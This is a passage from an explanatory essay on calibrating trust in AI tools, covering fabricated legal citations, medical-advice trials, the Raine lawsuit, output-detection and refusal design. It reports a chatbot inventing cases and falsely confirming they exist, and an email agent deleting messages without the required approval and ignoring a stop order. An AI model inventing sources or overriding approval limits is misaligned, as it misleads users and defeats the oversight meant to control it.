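A lawyer first told ChatGPT to argue that bankruptcy paused the time limit for suing. Then he asked it to "provide case law", "show me specific holdings" and "show me more cases". ChatGPT described decisions that no court had made, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. He cited them in a brief on 1 March 2023, though he had seen only excerpts.

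He looked for *Varghese* elsewhere and couldn't find it, though his testimony leaves it unclear whether this was before the brief or only before a later affidavit. He testified that when Avianca's lawyers questioned the cases, he had thought, "ChatGPT is finding that case somewhere", and that it might be unpublished or hard to get. This would have been a sensible inference if ChatGPT had been a search engine. The officer on the *Royal Majesty* who couldn't find a buoy reasoned in the same way, using the instrument to explain away the evidence against it.

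Schwartz also asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it answered that the case "does indeed exist" and was available in two legal databases. He gave the court conflicting accounts of why he had asked, one implying that the answer had misled him and the other that it had confirmed his suspicions.

Schwartz's prompts survive, so it is easier to establish what he believed at the start than it is in most accidents. He asked ChatGPT to show him more cases, as someone might ask a database, but he also asked it to argue a point, which nobody asks a database to do. Judge Castel reports Schwartz's explanation of why he first turned to ChatGPT and doesn't reject it. But Castel did reject the claim that Schwartz still couldn't imagine in early May that the cases were invented. By then Avianca's lawyers had written that they couldn't find most of the cases, the court had ordered copies, and Schwartz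 had failed to find two of them himself. Castel found that Schwartz and his colleague had acted in bad faith, through "acts of conscious avoidance" and misleading statements. A mistake about what ChatGPT was probably explains the brief, but it explains much less about the affidavit of 25 April, which presented excerpts from the invented decisions to the court as real.

By that stage, reading the decisions might have been enough to show that they were invented. *Varghese* begins as a claim over a man's death, then describes a different man who couldn't board an overbooked flight. Another invented decision cites itself as a precedent.

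A second lawyer, Peter LoDuca, trusted Schwartz too far. LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court. He checked it for style but read none of the cases, relying on Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. Kearns hadn't thought about city streets when he lent out his car, but LoDuca knew that Schwartz didn't practise in federal court and still didn't limit his trust.

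### Counting the cases that followed

Castel's $5,000 fine against the two lawyers and their firm is an early entry in *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist. It lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material generated by AI, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. The database had 1,455 cases on 17 May 2026. By 10 October it had 2,184, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to Vaquill, a legal data company that downloaded it on 12 October.

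This count includes errors other than invented citations. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) describes an analysis of 3,609 recorded errors, of which 53% were invented citations, 26% were misdescriptions of real cases and 20% were false quotations. The database relies on people sending cases in, as The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) notes, and it leaves out fakes that no court noticed. Nobody knows how many filings lawyers have prepared with AI and checked properly, so the total can't be turned into a rate.

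It isn't even clear whether the number of cases is rising or falling. Legal Reader reports 574 American cases in the first half of 2026, against 526 in all of 2025. But *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026) reports that the number worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026. Both can be true if the peak came early in the year. The number may have fallen because people became more careful or the models more accurate, or the most recent cases may not have reached the database yet.

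Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. The lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 as of 12 October. Nearly all of these came after *Mata*, so most of the lawyers had probably heard that a chatbot can invent a case.

In a Louisiana case from May 2026, a lawyer knew that the chatbot Claude had invented quotations in a brief he had written with it. The Straits Times reports that a law clerk caught them in the first draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reviewing it, believing it was accurate. The judge found seven quotations that were false or misrepresented and fined him $1,000. He seems to have assumed that a system that had just got quotations wrong could be relied on to correct them, much as Schwartz had asked ChatGPT to confirm that its own cases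 were real.

A filing can show that someone relied on a chatbot, but not why. They may have trusted it, or they may just have been in a hurry. Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, make this objection to research on programmers, which often treats accepting an assistant's code as trusting it. Time pressure and the task itself also affect what programmers accept, and many use these tools while doubting their accuracy. GitHub claimed in 2023 that its assistant was behind 46% of its users' code on average, which is a measure of reliance rather than trust.

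Lawyers who learned from *Mata* to use a proper legal database may also have misjudged which tools they can trust. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated in 17% to 33% of cases. Among the 117 American lawyers' entries that name a tool, Vaquill counted about 57 that mention ChatGPT or a related model and 30 to 40 that mention a product sold to lawyers. These counts don't show which is safer, because nobody knows how often lawyers use each.

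Judges have made the same mistake. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) describes an Oklahoma judge who drafted an order citing two cases that don't exist. He told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research.

### Good on paper, poor in conversation

Someone who asks a chatbot about a headache usually can't check the answer the way a lawyer can look up a case, and may be reassured by reports that language models pass medical exams. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) tested whether that reassurance is justified.

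The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK written scenarios about someone with a medical problem, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to say what might be wrong and what the person should do, from self-care to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models or, in the control group, any source they liked. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

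| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| People using their own sources | No worse than people using a model | No worse than people using a model |

The models evidently had the medical knowledge, at least for naming conditions, but the people using them didn't get the benefit of it. A written case sets out the facts, but in conversation a person has to decide which facts to mention without knowing which ones matter, and participants often left some out. Models also offered several possibilities, some wrong, and participants had to choose between them. Two people described very similar symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and one was told to lie down in a dark room while the other was told to seek emergency care.

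A written case and a conversation about the same illness are therefore different contexts, even though both count as "medical questions". Anyone who trusts a chatbot's personal advice because of its exam results is making the kind of inference that Vafa and colleagues measured, from how a system answers one question to how it will answer another that looks related. Developers can make the same inference from their own tests. Bean and colleagues found that neither standard medical tests nor conversations with simulated patients predicted how badly real people would do.

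The trial doesn't show that participants trusted the models too much. Some answered wrongly even though the model had mentioned a relevant condition, which looks more like too little trust, or like not knowing which of its suggestions to believe. Participants were also acting out a scenario, whereas a person who is actually ill knows things the scenario leaves out but may be too frightened to describe them well.

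All three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) came out in the spring of 2024. A newer model might ask better questions, which could narrow the gap considerably, but only another trial with the public would show whether it does.

In a 2026 trial, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, 46 physicians made 736 paired decisions about skin conditions with a model's help. Their invitations didn't mention that the model's answers or citations were wrong on some questions. The doctors became more accurate overall but also relied on the model when they shouldn't have. Patients will probably find it harder than doctors to tell which answers to reject, though the trial didn't include any patients.

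### The disappearing disclaimer

Chatbots have become much less likely to warn people about their limits when answering medical questions. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often models released over several years gave medical disclaimers, such as a statement that the model is no substitute for a doctor. The share of answers to medical questions that included one fell from 26.3% in 2022 to just under 1% in 2025. For answers about medical images, the share fell from 19.6% in 2023 to about 1%.

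The models also became more accurate over this period, so a developer could argue that the warnings were less necessary. Many users had probably stopped reading them anyway. But the models improved mostly on written questions, and Bean and colleagues found that accuracy on such questions poorly predicts what people get out of a conversation. The study of warnings counted words in answers and didn't measure whether anyone's beliefs changed.

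Companies still state the limit elsewhere. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT Health in January 2026, it said the product was meant to support medical care, not to diagnose or treat. That is clear enough as a legal statement but harder for a user to apply. Someone who uploads a blood test and asks what it means may well want a diagnosis, and the chatbot can give an answer that is hard to distinguish from one. The user would have to remember a sentence from a launch page or the terms of use to know that the product wasn't intended for that question.

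### *Raine v. OpenAI*

A lawsuit in California depends partly on how much legal weight such terms carry. In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI over the death of their son Adam, who killed himself that April at age 16. According to their complaint, he first used ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to confide in it. They allege that over months of conversation it encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from turning to his family, and that OpenAI designed it defectively and failed to warn of the danger.

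In its answer that November, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least partly to misuse of ChatGPT. It pointed out that its terms forbid anyone under 18 to use ChatGPT without a parent's consent, and forbid all users to use it for self-harm or bypass its safeguards. It also said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that the company was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT in the way it was programmed to act.

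Both accounts are claims by parties to a lawsuit, but the disagreement doesn't depend on every detail being true. OpenAI's terms excluded these conversations and ChatGPT continued them anyway, just as Autopilot ran on roads that its manual excluded. OpenAI can argue that a message urging someone to get help is a far more specific warning than a paragraph in a manual, while the Raines can answer that a warning loses its effect if the conversation continues as before.

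On the day the family sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. Few users would guess this. People usually expect someone who has listened to them for months to understand them better, so a long conversation may strengthen what Manzini and colleagues call alignment trust while the safeguards weaken.

Adam may not have had a particular false belief about ChatGPT. A person in that much distress may not be thinking about what a system is for at all. That is a reason to doubt that the terms could have helped him much, whatever a court decides about their legal effect.

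### From a toy inbox to a real one

An agent can do harm directly, while a chatbot's mistakes can do harm only if someone believes or acts on them. Manzini and colleagues warned in 2024 that an assistant carrying out a long series of actions with little supervision may cause an accident if there is even one it can't perform safely. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete a ten-step task without a mistake about 90% of the time, but a hundred-step task only about 37% of the time. Someone who has watched it do short tasks could therefore badly overestimate how reliable it is on long ones.

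Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described a related failure on social media in February 2026. She had been using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to sort email. It was supposed to suggest which messages to archive or delete, then wait for her approval before acting. This had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, so she gave it access to her real one.

The agent began deleting messages without asking. She told it from her phone to stop, but it carried on, and she had to run to the computer it was on. By her account, the real inbox was so large that it triggered *compaction*, in which the software summarizes the earlier part of a long session to make room for more. Her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process.

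Yue was right about the task, and the agent was the same one she had tested. Only the size of the inbox had changed. More successful weeks on the small inbox wouldn't have exposed the problem, because it never held enough to trigger compaction. Yue is the only source for both the sequence of events and the diagnosis, but she had little to gain from telling the story. She called it a beginner's mistake and said she had become overconfident.

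She seems to have had enough general knowledge, since her job was to study how AI systems depart from what people want, but she didn't know one fact about how this agent handled long sessions. The instruction to wait was also only text in the agent's memory, a soft constraint in the NTSB's terms, while the agent actually had permission to delete email.

### When a correct belief goes out of date

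Someone's accurate idea of what AI can do may become outdated without their noticing. The ARC Prize Foundation runs ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out unfamiliar interactive environments that people can solve. When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best score by a leading model was 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard set-up for comparing models, according to the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

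A person who concluded in March that the leading models were hopeless at this kind of problem was right and had good evidence. If she still believed it in October, she was wrong, because the leading models had changed, even though her evidence about the earlier ones was still accurate. The same can happen with a single product, because a company can replace the model behind a chatbot without changing the chatbot's name or appearance. Manzini and colleagues give this as one reason people underestimate assistants, since someone who has used an older version may not know what later updates have added.

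Even Schwartz's belief that ChatGPT was a kind of search engine became partly true in 2023, when OpenAI began letting it search the web. A lawyer would still be unwise to cite a case he hadn't read, because a system that can search may not do so for every question, and the legal tools that Magesh and colleagues tested made mistakes even after retrieving real documents.

People correct outdated beliefs about a system more easily when they trust it too much than when they trust it too little. Someone who trusts it too much keeps using it and may eventually see it fail, but someone who trusts it too little stops using it and gets no new evidence. A tenant who got a useless answer about her deposit in 2023 may never ask again, and so won't find out that the answers have improved.

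Underuse is harder to count than overuse. No database lists the court cases that people lost because they didn't ask a chatbot for help, or the symptoms they ignored because they had heard that chatbots make things up. Manzini and colleagues list benefits that people may forgo, including personalised education, better productivity at work and, if public services come to be accessed through assistants, healthcare or government benefits. They think distrust is likely to be concentrated in groups such as older people and communities that earlier technologies have left worse off, which could widen existing inequalities.

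These losses occur only if the system is good at the task, and a rising test score doesn't establish that. An assistant that can master unfamiliar puzzles may still give poor advice about a headache to someone who doesn't know which symptoms to mention. In Dreyfuss and Raux's experiment, though, the parents who gave up on Dewey, a mostly useful chatbot, probably did lose something.

Many of the Americans in Charlotin's database who represented themselves may have had no affordable alternative. Telling them never to use a chatbot could leave them with no help. The tenant with the withheld deposit could reasonably use one to understand her landlord's letter and decide what to ask at an advice centre. If it cites a court decision, she can look it up before relying on it. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where he could have looked up decisions.

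## What helps people learn where a system can be trusted?

A tenant can look up a court decision, but a clinician usually has no quick way to check a software aid's reading of a child's X-ray. She could avoid relying on a wrong reading if someone taught her beforehand that the developers tested the aid only on adults, if the screen warned her about an unfamiliar image, or if the aid refused to read it. Training changes what she believes, a warning gives her information at the moment of use, and a refusal limits what she can do. Any of the three may also cause her to ignore, or never receive, readings that would have been right.

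### Describing where a system fails

The simplest way to change people's beliefs about a system is to tell them which cases it gets wrong. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested this with 225 people recruited online, who looked for fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite photographs or identified birds. Some worked alone and some saw an AI's answers. A third group saw the answers and also, when the AI was bad at that kind of item, a description such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

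The researchers fixed the AI's answers in advance so that everyone saw the same number of errors. Each participant judged 30 items. The AI answered 19 of the 20 ordinary items correctly, but only two of the five in one difficult group and one of the five in another.

The descriptions helped most with two similar kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on these birds than people working alone, and the description undid that harm. But with the reviews, descriptions didn't improve accuracy on either difficult group. Cabrera and colleagues think participants didn't know whether to override the AI. Yet a review is either fake or genuine, so anyone who read that the AI was right 20% of the time could have reversed its answer and been right 80% of the time. People may need advice on what to do as well as a failure rate.

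On reviews and birds, participants given descriptions were more accurate across all 30 items than those working alone. They were not more accurate on satellite photographs, which people got about 90% right without help. They did not do significantly better overall in any task than people who saw only the AI's answers, but with about 25 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The descriptions don't seem to have discouraged people from accepting the AI's good answers, since accuracy on the ordinary items didn't fall.

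The description appeared beside each difficult item, so participants didn't have to recognize which items were difficult. A clinician who has only read a leaflet would need to recognize them unaided.

### Training people before they start

Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, used software to create a short course on when to rely on an AI. The software compares people's answers with the AI's and looks for groups of similar examples where people should rely on the AI more, or less, than they do. A language model describes each group, for example as "clear motorways at night", then revises the description when given examples that fit it but don't belong to the group.

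In each lesson, the learner tries an example with the AI's help and finds out whether they and the AI were right. They then read the description of the group and a recommendation to use or ignore the AI there. At the end they repeat any lessons they got wrong.

The researchers tested the course on people looking for traffic lights in blurred photographs of roads, with 50 people in each condition. Those who took the course were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who used the AI without taking the course. They also chose the AI's answer more often, 25.5% of the time compared with 16.5%. Everyone had already seen a card, much like a model card, that gave the AI's accuracy for several kinds of photograph, so the course seems to have taught people something that a written summary didn't.

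In a second test, on multiple-choice exam questions, the course made no difference. People got 52.8% right alone and about 75% with the AI, whether or not they had taken the course. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the AI was so much better than the participants that there was little to gain from knowing its weak spots.

This kind of course can cover only the cases for which developers have data. If nobody has collected children's X-rays, the software can't detect that an aid fails on them. But the developers know that all their images came from adults, and they can tell clinicians this without testing the aid on children.

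Training can also be more general. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, studied how teaching people about machine learning affects their use of models. One useful lesson is that a model often does worse on data unlike its training data. This applies even to a system with no documentation. It doesn't tell the clinician which patients are unlike those in the training data, but it gives her a reason to ask. If nobody can answer, she may trust the aid less for every patient, including the adults it works well for.

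An experiment at Delft University of Technology, reported in *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024), suggests that this drawback is real. In the experiment, 234 people judged ten hotel reviews with an AI's help. Most then did a debugging exercise, in which they looked for faults in the AI's answers to eight more reviews and in the words it highlighted as reasons, and received feedback. A control group of 57 judged the same eight reviews in the usual way. Everyone then judged another ten. The AI was correct on 80% of the reviews in the first and last sets, but on only half of the eight in the exercise.

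The exercise didn't help people estimate the AI's accuracy. Among those who did it, the share of correct judgements fell from 67% to 63%, although they could have reached 80% by following the AI every time. When they disagreed with the AI at first, they switched to its answer 34% of the time before the exercise and 28% after it, though this drop may be due to chance.

Participants had trusted the AI too little at the start, estimating that it was right about 58% of the time, so teaching them that it makes mistakes was probably the wrong approach. But the changes in reliance didn't differ significantly between the groups, including the control group. Some of the decline may therefore have been due to tiredness, since people took 51 minutes on average to finish a study that the researchers expected to take 30.

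### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Software can help people detect unfamiliar cases. Park, Awadalla and colleagues (2021) show why this would be useful in *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection*. They gave photographs of faces to a model that sorts skin lesions into seven types, and it classified every face as a vascular lesion.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input by how far it is from the training data. One method, applied to images of lesions, uses the numbers that a model computes internally as it processes an image. Images of the same type of lesion form a cluster, and the detector measures how far a new image is from the nearest cluster, allowing for how spread out the cluster is. Developers then run familiar images through the detector and set a threshold so that 95% of them score below it. The detector flags any image that scores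 above it. Developers don't need unfamiliar images to set the threshold, but the detector will wrongly flag 5% of familiar ones.

Park and colleagues tried three detectors on the skin model. Two flagged 95% to 100% of faces and of pictures of things like cats and aeroplanes, while the third flagged no faces. On skin photographs from a different collection, the model's accuracy fell from 92% to 74%, but the two better detectors flagged only 10% and 26% of these photographs. They were therefore weakest on images that looked suitable, which a person would probably also find hardest to question.

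Suppose the X-ray aid has a detector that flags 5% of adults' images and 26% of children's, and the clinician again gives it 900 images of adults and 100 of children. It wrongly flags 45 adults' images, correctly flags 26 children's, and misses the other 74. If the aid reads 70% of those 74 correctly, about 22 wrong readings reach her without a warning. The aid reads about 43 of the 45 flagged adults' images correctly, but she may now reject those readings. The developers can reduce either problem by moving the detector's threshold, but not both at once. In this table, the middle row is the example above and the other detection rates are invented.

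| Adults who pass | Adults wrongly flagged | Children flagged | Children missed | Share of warnings that concern children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9 | 10 | 90 | 53% |
| 95% | 45 | 26 | 74 | 37% |
| 80% | 180 | 60 | 40 | 25% |

The warnings become less useful if children are rare. If 10 of 1,000 patients were children, the middle threshold would give the clinician about 50 false alarms and only two or three warnings about children. She might well start ignoring the warnings, as the ship's crew did with the oversensitive fire detector.

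### Showing the result to the user

Park and colleagues also studied how people respond to a detector's score by showing 192 people recruited online a series of invented screening results for skin cancer, lung problems and Parkinson's disease. Some results came with a "confidence score" from 0 to 100, which measured how familiar the input was. Compared with results without a score, people trusted results with high scores more and results with low scores less. The scores had a weaker effect on whether people would make a medical decision based on the result.

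In the study, inputs scored higher when they were familiar. A real detector would make mistakes, and every input that passes the threshold scores at least 90 on this scale, so all 74 children that the X-ray aid's detector missed would too. The clinician might also take 90 to mean a 90% chance that the reading is correct, when it measures only how much the image resembles the training data. The lung model, for example, was right about only 78.5% of recordings, even though they came from the collection its developers had trained it on.

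A display can reassure people as well as warn them. The title *Warnings and Endorsements* suggests two ways to help people work with AI when some cases are outliers, meaning unlike the rest. An endorsement could stop people from becoming suspicious of ordinary cases, but it would make a missed outlier more dangerous. Even without endorsements, a clinician who is used to warnings may take the absence of one to mean that all is well.

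A system can also report doubt about its answer, even when the input is familiar. In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model as it sorted images. One version reported high confidence whether it was right or wrong, while the other's reported confidence more closely matched its accuracy. People did better with the second version and became more willing to rely on it over time, so accurate expressions of doubt don't have to put people off a system.

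For *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues asked 404 people to answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional AI search engine. When its answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance. If a chatbot began every answer with "I'm not sure", users couldn't use the phrase to decide which answers to check, and it could put them off good ones.

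### Can a language model report its own limits?

Language models can express doubt, but the way developers score them may discourage it. Adam Kalai and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model then scores best by always guessing. They propose telling the model to answer only if its chance of being right is above some level *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If its chance of being right is *p*, its expected score for answering is:

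*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score for answering is above zero only when *p*, the chance of being right, is greater than *t*. If *t* is 0.75, a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong answer loses 3. A model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should respond "I don't know."

OpenAI, where most of these researchers worked, compared two of its models on short factual questions. o4-mini declined to answer 1% of them, got 24% right and 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. The more cautious model gave far fewer wrong answers and only slightly fewer right ones. The models differed in other ways too, so caution may not explain the whole difference.

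Knowing whether one can do a task is closer to knowing one's scope. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Casey Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at particular tasks. All the models were overconfident, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they would complete. Several became more overconfident as they worked through multi-step tasks, which is worrying for anyone who leaves an agent to work alone. Newer models may be better at predicting their own success.

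Researchers can also estimate a model's uncertainty without asking the model to report it. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check facts and calculated its certainty from how it divided probability between "true" and "false". An even split meant the greatest uncertainty. But a model can strongly favour one answer even when it isn't suited to the question. For example, an X-ray aid could assign nearly all its probability to "fracture" when the image shows only a child's growth plate.

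A language model also has no direct access to information about what its developers tested. If a user asks whether it is designed to interpret blood tests, its answer can draw only on its training data, its instructions and anything it looks up. Developers can include a statement of scope in the instructions for the model to repeat when it is useful. This helps only if the statement is accurate, and the model may not always repeat it correctly.

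### Why explanations may raise trust without teaching scope

An explanation usually covers one answer. Suppose the X-ray aid reports a fracture in a child and highlights a gap near the end of the bone. The gap is a growth plate, but the highlight looks just like those the clinician has seen on hundreds of real fractures in adults. The highlight gives her a reason to believe this reading but doesn't show that the developers never tested the aid on children. Cabrera and colleagues draw a similar distinction between explaining why a system gave an answer and describing the patterns in its answers.

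Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds that a convincing explanation can misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Such an explanation may give users unjustified confidence and hide the ways a model fails. Even an accurate explanation would leave out how often the same reasoning goes wrong with children.

People may do better with evidence they can check themselves. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, 208 people saw an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims and decided whether to use each verdict or do more research. Some also saw an explanation of the verdict or of the AI's uncertainty, and everyone could open the documents behind it. Participants overwhelmingly named the documents as the most useful source, whether or not the AI was right. Those who trusted the AI more tended to use its explanations, and those who trusted it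 less, the documents. The explanations may have increased trust, or people who already trusted the AI may have seen less need to check.

The documents were one click away in the same window, which probably helped. In earlier research that Warren and colleagues describe, people opened links to outside sources only 22% to 28% of the time. Evidence helps only people who can judge it. For example, looking at the X-ray again won't help a clinician who can't tell a growth plate from a fracture.

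### What participants learned about the limits

People can rely on a system more appropriately on average without knowing where it fails. In the study by He and colleagues, participants said how many of ten answers they thought the AI had got right, which doesn't show whether anyone thought it was worse at some kinds of review. In the traffic-light test, Mozannar and colleagues measured accuracy and how often people chose the AI's answer, and afterwards asked them how they had decided when to rely on it. Those who had taken the course mentioned things like the type of road more often, but this was an informal comparison summarized by a language model.

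An earlier study by Mozannar and others measured beliefs more directly. The researchers used a simulated AI, so they knew exactly where it was weak, and asked participants to describe those areas. Only half of the participants described them accurately, and that half did significantly better at the task than the rest. Correct beliefs may have helped them, though people who are good at spotting patterns might also be better at the task itself.

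Park and colleagues gave participants five inputs of each type and asked which ones the model could handle. They scored each answer by dividing the number of suitable inputs chosen by the number of inputs that were suitable, chosen or both. If inputs 1, 2 and 3 are suitable and someone picks 1, 2 and 4, the score is 2 divided by 4, or 0.5. The averages were 0.75 for images, 0.66 for sounds and 0.64 for movement data. The researchers concluded that people had learned from the confidence scores, but they didn't test people who had never seen them, so participants may have already known some of the answers.

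### Restricting what a system will do

A restriction can work even if the user has learned nothing. For example, the X-ray software could check the patient's date of birth and block images of children, even if the clinician doesn't know about the training data, hasn't read the manual or is too tired to think about either. Limiting where a driver can switch on an assistance system works the same way.

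Software can also pass a case to a person instead of refusing it, which researchers call deferral. A second model typically decides whether the AI or the person should handle each case. Mozannar and colleagues simulated a similar arrangement for the traffic-light task, in which their rules chose between the person's answer and the AI's. About 82% of the decisions were right, close to what people achieved after taking the course. The comparison is rough, because the simulation didn't use the same people and photographs.

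Whether a refusal reduces errors depends on what happens instead. If the aid refuses all 100 children, it withholds 70 correct readings and 30 wrong ones. A specialist who is right 90% of the time would make 10 mistakes on these children, so the refusal would prevent 20 errors if staff would otherwise have accepted every reading. But at night the only alternative may be a junior doctor who is right 60% of the time, in which case the refusal would add 10 errors.

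The people a system refuses may be those it already serves worst. Park and colleagues give the example of a model for diagnosing skin conditions that was trained only on people with pale skin. Its detector might reject photographs from people with darker skin. Refusing may be safer than giving them a bad diagnosis, but it leaves them without a service that others have. Developers could at least use the rejected photographs to decide whose data to collect next.

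A hospital could let staff override a refusal if they record a reason. Staff could then still deliberately use a system outside its designed scope, as the nurse did when carefully using the translator with the Lao-speaking patient. But the safeguard would again depend on what staff believe, and people who override refusals every day may stop thinking about the reason they type.

Restrictions can also cause new mistakes about scope, because users may assume that a system can handle whatever it doesn't refuse. If the clinician's aid rejects every patient with a child's date of birth, she could reasonably conclude that it checks everyone's age. She would then have more reason than before to trust its reading of the tall 16-year-old's X-ray, which arrived with a name and a number but no date of birth.
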